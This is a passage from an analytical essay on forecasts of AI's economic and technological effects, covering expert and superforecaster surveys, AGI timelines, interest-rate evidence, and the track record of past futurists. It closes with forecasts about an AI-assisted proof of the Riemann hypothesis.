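Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

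Respondents forecast American economic statistics for 2030 and 2050. They first gave their overall view, then a separate forecast for each of three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
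- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and its robots can work in any home or factory.

AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person can today. The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how many people use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups gave similar forecasts, with averages for the rapid scenario ranging from 13% (superforecasters) to 18% (the public). The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly growth in total output. The 2050 figures are averages for 2045 to 2049. The last column shows the range from the median low estimate to the median high estimate. Respondents thought their low estimate had a 10% chance of being too high and their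 high estimate a 10% chance of being too low.

| Group | 2030, overall view | 2050, overall view | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid | 80% interval for 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

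No group's median forecast is near the 30% threshold for explosive growth, even assuming AI will surpass people at most tasks within five years.

Economists expect fewer Americans to work and wealth to become more concentrated in the rapid scenario. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The median economist expects that share to fall to 58.3% by 2050 overall, and to 55% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one. The richest tenth of households, who held 71% of the country's wealth in 2023, would hold 80%. They last held that much in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey. Americans' average life satisfaction would fall from 6.7 on a ten-point scale in 2024 to 6.5.

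These forecasts are modest compared with the growth from 1900 to 1950. They imply an economy 1.85 times as large in 2050 as in 2025 overall, or 2.3 times as large in the rapid scenario. From 1900 to 1950, the economy grew 2.4-fold per person, so even the rapid scenario falls slightly short of that, though over 25 years rather than 50. Economists expect much slower growth in median household income, from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050 (a 16% gain), or $100,000 in the rapid scenario (24%). Either they expect richer households to receive most of the growth, or many of them didn't compare their answers to the two questions.

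Only 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey. They also wanted to include famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two are among the 69. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, which changed the results very little. Weighting can't correct for other traits that made people willing to spend a working day on the questions.

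### Why strong AI need not mean fast growth

The average economist gives a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and yet the median forecast for growth is 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% of recent years. This looks like a contradiction, but the numbers fit together. For 2030, the median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

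0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The surveyed economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is also more optimistic than it looks, because an ageing population would otherwise slow the economy. Karger and colleagues cite two other long-run forecasts for the late 2040s, of 1.3% and 1.6%, which are about a percentage point lower. Not all of that gap is due to AI, since the surveyed economists expect 2.0% growth even if AI progress is slow.

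Much of the reasoning in the economists' written explanations combined the weak-link argument with political obstacles. They most often mentioned the time that new technology takes to spread, noting that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres, along with trade wars, climate change and lower immigration. Several doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Others thought the rapid scenario might reduce growth if many people left the workforce, social unrest broke out or AI caused a catastrophe.

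The economists expect slower growth than in the extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues simulated, largely because they expect people to use AI less. The AI in the economists' rapid scenario is at least as capable, but they expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of all cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15%.

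That explanation is reasonable for 2030 but less convincing for 2050. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, growth should be much faster once adoption has caught up, and economists expect AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050. Yet their growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The AI experts' forecast rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, which fits the explanation better. Economists may believe that some bottlenecks are permanent, as in the simulations where people always keep a few essential tasks. They may also have relied too heavily on historical data. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey's web page displayed that data prominently beside each question.

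### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they expect AI to progress at different rates, rather than because they disagree about economics. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from a group of academic economists.

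Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' forecasts. For growth in 2030, they found four parts:

- 79% is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario;
- 16% is disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario;
- 5% is each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen;
- 0.3% is disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

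By this measure, the economists disagree far more about AI's economic effects than about how capable AI will be. Mostly, though, they are unsure. The spread of the pooled growth forecasts is a third wider in the rapid scenario than overall, so an economist who learned today that this scenario was certain would become less sure about growth.

The result applies less clearly to 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who both assume the rapid scenario can still imagine very different AI in 2050. The method would count that as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also admit that the rapid scenario may be less extreme than what some people in the industry expect. Cunningham could therefore be right about the gap between economists and the heads of AI companies, even if Karger and colleagues are right about the gaps among economists.

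A second survey suggests that the speed of AI progress matters little to these growth forecasts. In February 2026, another panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice as much as in the first survey, but still predicted growth of 2.5% in 2030. This is because shifting ten percentage points of probability from a world with growth of about 2.3% to one with 3.3% raises average growth by only 0.1 percentage points.

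### The Technological Richter Scale

That second panel was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. The institute lists its members as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They answer new questions every month and sometimes answer old ones again. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, asking the same people again helps separate real changes of mind from noise. With a new sample each time, a shift could just mean that different people had answered.

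GDP is a poor measure of how much daily life changes, so LEAP also uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Silver explains, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, that the scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each level stands for a multiple of the one below. LEAP asked its members where AI will stand on this scale by 2040. These are the average probabilities from April and May 2026, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

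| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: technology of the decade, or less | credit cards, the VCR | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

LEAP had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than a level in either direction. The public's answers, which had started lower, hardly changed. A rise of 0.2 to 0.4 in nine months is fast for a question about 2040, but the next change could be in the other direction.

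The moderate scenario certainly includes Level 8, since electricity and cars accounted for much of the change from 1900 to 1950, but it excludes Level 10. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, lists the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the only past event at that level. The blogger thinks AI could match it if accompanied by equally able robots and big advances in materials and manufacturing.

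Level 9 is harder to place. The Forecasting Research Institute has used the Industrial Revolution as one example of it. That revolution transformed how people lived without changing their bodies or minds, and it never required economic growth of more than a few percent a year. But it took well over a century, so an equal change between now and 2040 would be about ten times as fast, and people might well lose control of events. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects an even larger change, "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster".

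The experts give about a 65% chance of moderate or less change by 2040 if Level 9 counts as too much change, and 89% if it counts as moderate. Both figures include the 30% chance of Level 7 or lower, where AI matters less than electricity did and other technologies would have to supply most of the change. They also cover only AI's effects by 2040. Electricity would have scored poorly in 1896, fourteen years after Edison's first power station, and AI that is at Level 8 in 2040 might later reach a higher level.

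### When the panel expects AGI

The same round of LEAP included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

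The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. They give a 20% chance that it doesn't, so their overall probability of AGI is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and about 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the medians of the two answers may come from different people. The panel's typical view is therefore that the world of 2050 probably won't have AGI and the world of 2100 probably will. Earlier surveys gave similar dates. In one cited by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate among 2,778 AI researchers for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047.

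The wording of such questions can change what the answers mean. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030. But it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. A reader objected that this is not a probability, because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its report. The AGI question is also about the panel's opinion, but the answer to it is a probability.

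Most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). At least one of the panel's forecasts already looks too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the survey was still open METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. If AI keeps advancing faster than the panel expects, the forecast dates for AGI should move earlier. The growth forecasts would change less, because the economists expected modest growth even from very capable AI.

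### Forecasts for 2100 and 2122

Few people make careful forecasts about 2100. The best-known question about it is Jgalt's *Will the human condition change fundamentally before 2100?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. Around October 2024, the median forecast from 272 people was 99%.

If that is right, and "fundamentally" means what Bostrom meant by posthumanity, the moderate scenario is almost certainly wrong for 2100. But Metaculus files the question under Nick Bostrom, the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, which suggests changes of very different sizes. Industrialisation changed the human condition in the ordinary sense, yet a similar change over 75 years could fit the moderate scenario. The 99% also comes from people who chose to answer a question about radical change on a site popular with followers of AI. At about the same time, forecasters there gave a 78% chance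 that the world would remain "normal" through 2030, by a separate set of criteria.

In 2022, Metaculus ran a tournament based on data from the website Our World in Data, asking for forecasts of 30 measures of human progress in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Anyone could enter the public version, where an average of 19 people answered each question. About 20 professionals, chosen from the most accurate 2% of the site's forecasters, answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasoning.

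The forecasts of world income per person depart further from existing trends at later dates. For 2032, the most common forecast was that existing trends would continue. For 2052, the forecasters saw the potential for a "light take-off", as automation spreads and energy gets cheaper. Some expected average world income to reach about $60,000, which requires growth of 4.2% a year for 30 years. That would multiply income by 3.4, well above the American rise from 1900 to 1950 and in 30 years instead of 50, and it could happen without a singularity.

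For 2122, the forecasters generally expected most countries to have economies as advanced as Scandinavia's today. If that means a world average of about $60,000, it would take growth of only 1.2% a year. But a few calculated rates of up to 40% a year through 2122, which Metaculus says would make income per person 78,000 times as large. Those figures don't match, because 40% growth for a hundred years would multiply income by about 400 trillion. At that rate, a 78,000-fold rise would take only 34 years. The forecasters may have had a late burst of growth in mind, or someone may have made a mistake, so the exact number deserves little weight.

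The professionals' Scandinavian forecast, of an economy like Denmark's, seems odd beside their comments on other questions. In discussing the cost of reading a human genome, they were confident that by 2122 AGI would have existed for decades and would have drastically changed the human condition. On space travel, they estimated that tens to hundreds of millions of people would spend much of the year away from Earth.

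The forecasters also had little reason to reconcile these forecasts. Metaculus paid $16,000 in prizes for accuracy on the 2023 and 2025 questions. For the three later dates, it offered $4,000 for good comments but no prizes for accuracy, because the results were too far off to wait for.

### How one median can hide two futures

The mixture of Scandinavia and 40% growth may come from the way people summarise forecasts. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of 2% growth in 2100 and a 30% chance of 30% growth. The median is 2%, which doesn't reflect the second possibility. The mean is 10.4%, a rate this forecaster considers impossible. If the chance of explosive growth rises to 45%, the median stays at 2%, but at 55% it jumps to 30%.

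Davidson's median growth forecast for this century falls between 1.5% and 5%, but he gave that range only a quarter of his probability, less than he gave explosive growth. His single best guess would therefore have looked like an ordinary economist's. Karger and colleagues report similar odds from *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. When the odds are that even, the median is close to meaningless.

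The economists' survey would miss such beliefs even if respondents held them. Karger and colleagues asked each person for low, middle and high estimates, with a 10% chance of an outcome below the low one and a 10% chance of one above the high one. An economist who saw a 9% chance of 30% growth could leave it out of all three. To pool the answers, the researchers fitted a bell curve, which has only one peak, to each person's growth forecasts and capped extreme values at 10% growth. These methods are sensible for studying typical opinion, but they can't reveal a second cluster of possible outcomes far from the first.

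Some of the AI experts' answers still hint at a singularity. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them gave a middle estimate of 10% growth or more for 2050, and a quarter saw at least a 10% chance of growth near 16% or higher. Since 47 AI experts answered, each quarter is about a dozen people. The group's median was 5.3%, and some of the experts expected about 3%.

For the question about the human condition, the median forecast on Metaculus was 99% but the mean was 86.3%, so a fair number of forecasters must have been much less certain than the median suggests. For example, the mean would be that low if 87% of them answered 99% and the other 13%, about 35 people, answered 1%, though the real spread was probably less extreme.

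Averaging levels on a logarithmic scale understates the importance of the highest level, which is the opposite of the problem with a single growth figure. The experts' average level for AI on the Technological Richter Scale is 8.06, which suggests an impact similar to electricity's. But if each step means ten times the impact, as a step on the earthquake scale means ten times the shaking, the 11% chance they give Level 10 contributes about 80% of AI's expected impact.

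### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their beliefs are interesting even to people who distrust surveys. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected either explosive growth or human extinction.

If you expect to be a hundred times richer in 2050, an extra dollar will mean little to you then, so you have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If you expect to be dead, you have even less reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers plentiful, and the interest rate rises until they balance. The standard formula is roughly

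r = ρ + θg + x

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ measures impatience, and g is the expected growth of consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. With 2% growth, a 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate from 3% to 13%.

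Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below such levels. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues argued that either investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or they are badly wrong and anyone who knows better could profit by betting that rates will rise. Their paper adds evidence from many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, a link economists had disputed.

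In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth. In the standard theory, the fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. Even an impressive model can have this effect if investors expected a better one. But there were few major releases in those two years, and bond yields also respond to much other news.

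Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory itself, arguing that economic growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the goods we already have. If AI is about to produce a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more in 2050 than now, and sensible people would save to buy it. That saving would lower interest rates as transformative AI approached.

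A different change to the theory makes low interest rates even harder to explain. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much of the automated labour it will control, so households compete for wealth beforehand. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If the model is right, short-term rates should already be very high, unless few people expect transformative AI soon or few believe that wealth will matter in this way.

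Even if the standard theory is correct, it gives a weaker test than the 31% above suggests, because that figure assumes investors are certain of explosive growth. If a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, that payment will be worth almost nothing to an owner whom explosive growth has made very rich, and nothing if humanity is extinct. A 20% chance of one or the other therefore lowers the bond's value today by about 20%. Spread over 30 years, that drop corresponds to only a small rise in the yearly interest rate.

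| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 8.0 points |

Low rates are good evidence that investors don't think a singularity by the 2050s is likely. But long-term rates can move by half a point for ordinary reasons, such as a change in government borrowing, so it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors saw a 10% or even a 20% chance of a singularity, or no chance at all.

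Investors who expect a singularity also have trouble profiting from that belief, which weakens the argument that they would already have pushed interest rates up. A bet on rising rates pays off only if other people come to expect a singularity too before it happens. The bet can lose money for years until they do, and any winnings may be worthless after the singularity. Hardly anyone trades bonds that mature in more than 50 years, so interest rates give almost no information about 2100.

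## How past forecasts of the next half-century turned out

People have long made predictions about the next fifty or a hundred years, and many of the dates they chose have passed. Every forecaster of 2050 has to choose between extending present trends and expecting something to break them, and the results of those earlier predictions help with that choice.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued for forecasting by extending existing trends in *Futurists have their heads in the clouds*, a 2021 post on The Intrinsic Perspective. The year 2050 was then 29 years away, so he looked back 29 years, to 1992, when mobile phones, personal computers and the internet already existed in early forms. A forecaster in 1992 could have foreseen much of 2021 by picking the right trends, without inventing anything. Hoel thinks famous futurists invent far too much. For example, the physicist Michio Kaku imagines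 a man in 2100 ordering breakfast from a robot cook by thought and then leaving in a magnetic car. Hoel also advises assuming that human nature will stay mostly the same. He expects that if Cicero came to the present, he would soon get used to the gadgets and start comparing Donald Trump to Sulla.

These rules are a method for predicting the moderate scenario, but they leave a forecaster a lot of freedom. Hoel's first prediction for 2050 is a fast-growing city on Mars, which he extrapolated from a decade of progress at private space companies.

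The method gave even less guidance on AI. Hoel predicted that by 2050 a few large companies would run AI assistants that help people write and prepare presentations, that machines would produce much of what people read, and that programmers, lawyers and artists would suffer most. In 2022, the pseudonymous science blog Slime Mold Time Mold applied the same method in *Predictions for 2050* and expected much less. It allowed for "decent chatbots" by 2050 but thought many image classifiers would still struggle to tell a dragonfly from a bus. OpenAI released ChatGPT before the end of 2022. Both forecasts extended the same trend, but they differed by decades because the method provides no way to estimate how fast a trend will progress.

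Slime Mold Time Mold also added its own rule, that trends are more likely to last if they return the world to how it was before the unusual twentieth century. It therefore predicted more pandemics and tariffs, and the United States did raise tariffs steeply in 2025. But the same rule would predict almost no economic growth, since that was normal for most of history.

### 1950 as seen from 1922

A sequel, Slime Mold Time Mold's *Predictions for 1950*, applies the method to the period that defines the moderate scenario. It is written as a newspaper column from 1922. The columnist predicts electric light in all but the poorest houses, a radio in every home, affordable electric refrigerators and shops full of frozen food. The columnist also expects Americans to keep moving to the cities, live-in servants to all but disappear, and women to take office jobs and enter Congress. Other predictions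 include a second world war and a worse depression.

Nearly all of this happened, and the early signs were there in 1922. Almost four in ten American homes had electric wiring, one Pittsburgh radio station had already broadcast a baseball game, and a household refrigerator cost about as much as a new car. But the blog's writers knew the answers, so the column isn't a track record. It shows that the right trends were visible, not that anyone would have picked them out from the wrong ones. Passenger airships also looked promising in the 1920s, and by 1950 they were gone. (Even with hindsight the column has one clear miss, since it expects Americans by 1950 to think nothing of a woman as president.)

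The column leaves out antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers, apart from a vague promise of "new and terrible weapons". An incrementalist in 1922 would have missed them too, because there was no trend to extend. Alexander Fleming didn't notice the effect of penicillin until 1928, and chemists in Berlin didn't split the uranium nucleus until 1938. The novelist H. G. Wells came closest, describing atomic bombs dropped from aircraft in *The World Set Free* (1914). Wells is the kind of forecaster Hoel warns against, and he also imagined many things that never happened.

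These omissions matter less for daily life than they seem to. Most of the change in American homes between 1922 and 1950 came from wires, pipes, engines and radios that already existed, and most of the fall in tuberculosis deaths came before there were drugs to treat the disease. Extending trends would have predicted how people lived in 1950 well, but it would have done badly at predicting what could kill everyone. A forecaster who extends trends today should probably expect the same, which is a good reason not to use the method to estimate risks.

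### Scoring the futurists

In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed a long list by John Elfreth Watkins of what might happen in the next hundred years. He correctly predicted that people would telephone across the world without wires and buy ready-cooked meals, but he wrongly expected mosquitoes to disappear and English to drop the letters C, X and Q. He also expected airships to be useful in war but never to compete with trains and ships for passengers. That was a sensible forecast given the trends of 1900, but it proved wrong within half a century. His list has no definite hit rate because many of his entries mix true claims with false ones.

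In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones and home computers, as well as human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light the ground at night. In 2002 the technology strategist Richard Albright reported that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in computing costs, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to follow. Some of the other forecasts were just early. Kahn and Wiener expected effective control of appetite and weight by 2000, and drugs that do this well reached the market about twenty years later.

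A forecaster's accuracy rating can depend heavily on who judges the predictions. Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, they rated about 42% as true or weakly true. Part of the gap comes from wording. If a forecaster writes that people commonly use some device, one judge may accept a million users while another requires a majority of households. In a later exercise, volunteers judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be false.

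Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the field for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score and that hardly any came with probabilities. A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because anyone can reach 95% with easy ones. So we can't tell from these records whether forecasters who extended trends were right more often than those who expected sudden breaks. The records do support the narrower claim that long-range forecasts do best where someone has measured a steady trend for decades, as in computing.

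### Trends that ended in infinity

That rule is awkward for Hoel's side, because believers in a singularity use it too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and based a "Law of Acceleration" on it. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Adams expected a break because he extended the trend too far, as von Foerster did with population, not because he expected anything to interrupt it.

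Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini report that he extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s, when human and artificial intelligence would merge. He has also long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029. Neither date has arrived, and the theory is hard to test in the meantime because a believer can explain any slowdown as a pause before the next technology takes over.

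I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993 and repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from always being thirty years away, Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

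The window for Vinge's forecast has four years left. He meant AI that surpasses people in every intellectual respect. AI in late 2026 is far better than people at some intellectual work, but it doesn't surpass them in all of it. Even the most famous AI result so far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in late 2026, needed months of expert guidance from a mathematician, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

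Suppose Vinge's surprise meant a 10% chance that superhuman intelligence would come after 2030 or never, and suppose he spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. The last four years then held about 14% of his probability. The first 22 years have almost passed without superhuman intelligence, so only that 14% and the 10% remain, and his confidence in arrival by 2030 should have fallen from 90% to 58%. This calculation considers only the passage of time. AI's improvement since 2022 is a reason for a higher estimate, but Vinge may have been overconfident to begin with, so the right figure may not be above 58%.

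He did better on the intermediate steps, giving a fair outline of what happened at a time when few homes had an internet connection. He based his window mostly on the growth of computer hardware, and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected machines to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. He thought the software would come only after the hardware had passed that point, and after many false starts. He also expected automation to move into higher and higher levels of work.

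### Vinge's signs that it had failed

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described what the world would look like if the singularity never came. His leading explanation was that nobody would work out how to write the software. He called this scenario the "Age of Failed Dreams" and listed its symptoms. His list is a useful test because he wrote it before anyone could tailor it to what happened.

Vinge's first symptom, that only software engineers would create software, no longer holds. The Riemann proof is a computer program of 17 million lines, probably more code than people have ever written in its language (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Vinge also expected projects that tried to use more powerful hardware to fail more and more spectacularly. Instead, today's AI came largely from giving similar software much more computing power.

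Another symptom Vinge described was failed automation projects, and the record on these is mixed. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending billions of dollars on it, which matches his description of failures so deep that the owner has to walk away. But Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, kept growing. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and Waymo's business was roughly doubling each year. Fully automating driving has so far been slow and expensive, but it has not proved impossible.

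Vinge thought such failures would reduce demand for better hardware, so chipmakers would slow down even without hitting a physical limit. Demand has grown enormously. Murphy and colleagues estimate that AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2024, and their median expert expects 7% by 2030. By their measure, private investors put $130 billion into AI in 2024. Single processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, about when Vinge's 1993 paper had said hardware might level off if the singularity was not coming. Chipmakers responded by running many processors side by side, which suits AI well.

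The remaining symptoms depend on that fall in demand. Vinge expected research on new materials to stagnate without new generations of computers. He also expected the world to end up with superb audio-visual entertainment and huge databases that no software could properly use, but companies now train AI on those databases.

By Vinge's own test, the singularity has not failed in the way he thought most plausible. This counts against only one version of the moderate scenario, the one in which AI never works very well. His list of symptoms does not cover a world where the software works but trials, permits, power stations and physical jobs hold back growth, which is the version most economists now defend. A crash in AI investment could still bring about some of his symptoms in the 14 years left before 2040.

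### A prize problem solved early

Forecasts from recent panels are easier to check than those in old books, because the panelists gave probabilities and the questions had written rules. In 2025 the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing group of experts, forecast whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and people had solved only one. The table gives the experts' answers, from Murphy and colleagues, and those of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on the panel.

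| By the end of | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 80% |

Forecasters who gave low numbers often argued that AI could recombine known techniques but lacked the creativity to develop new ones. One forecaster who works in mathematics wrote that current systems did not seem able to do this kind of work "at all". Those who gave high numbers often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January 2025, he said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see the solution within a year and a half.

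On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic. In his announcement, quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), Alpöge said he found the proof while "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

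Williams reports that in September OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis's forecast was therefore only about two months too early, although a rival company fulfilled it.

The panel's question is formally still open. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to accept a solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of its prize problems that people had solved before. Because of the two-year rule, nothing published after 2025 can count by the end of 2027, so Mayland put the chance of an accepted solution by then at only 2%. The Riemann proof may also have trouble getting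 into a journal. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A number theorist's guide, which Rubinstein (2026) posted with *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is 265 pages long, and its argument for the central inequality still assumes thirteen statements that only the code proves.

The rules also require most of a panel of five mathematicians to judge that Claude's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The panel would probably agree. The proof would not qualify under a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*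 (2024), because a person guided the work. The median date given by that question's 17 forecasters was December 2035.

The experts' error is smaller than it looks. To count by the end of 2030, a solution must be published by the end of 2028, so some of the forecasters who gave 20% may have been thinking about a deadline only three years away. An event with a 20% chance should also happen one time in five, and a quarter of the experts gave at least even odds. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls a 2025 finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The panel's forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete also looked too low before the survey had closed. Several misses in the same direction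 are fairly good evidence that such panels underestimate how quickly AI will become capable.

### Why the growth forecasts may still be right

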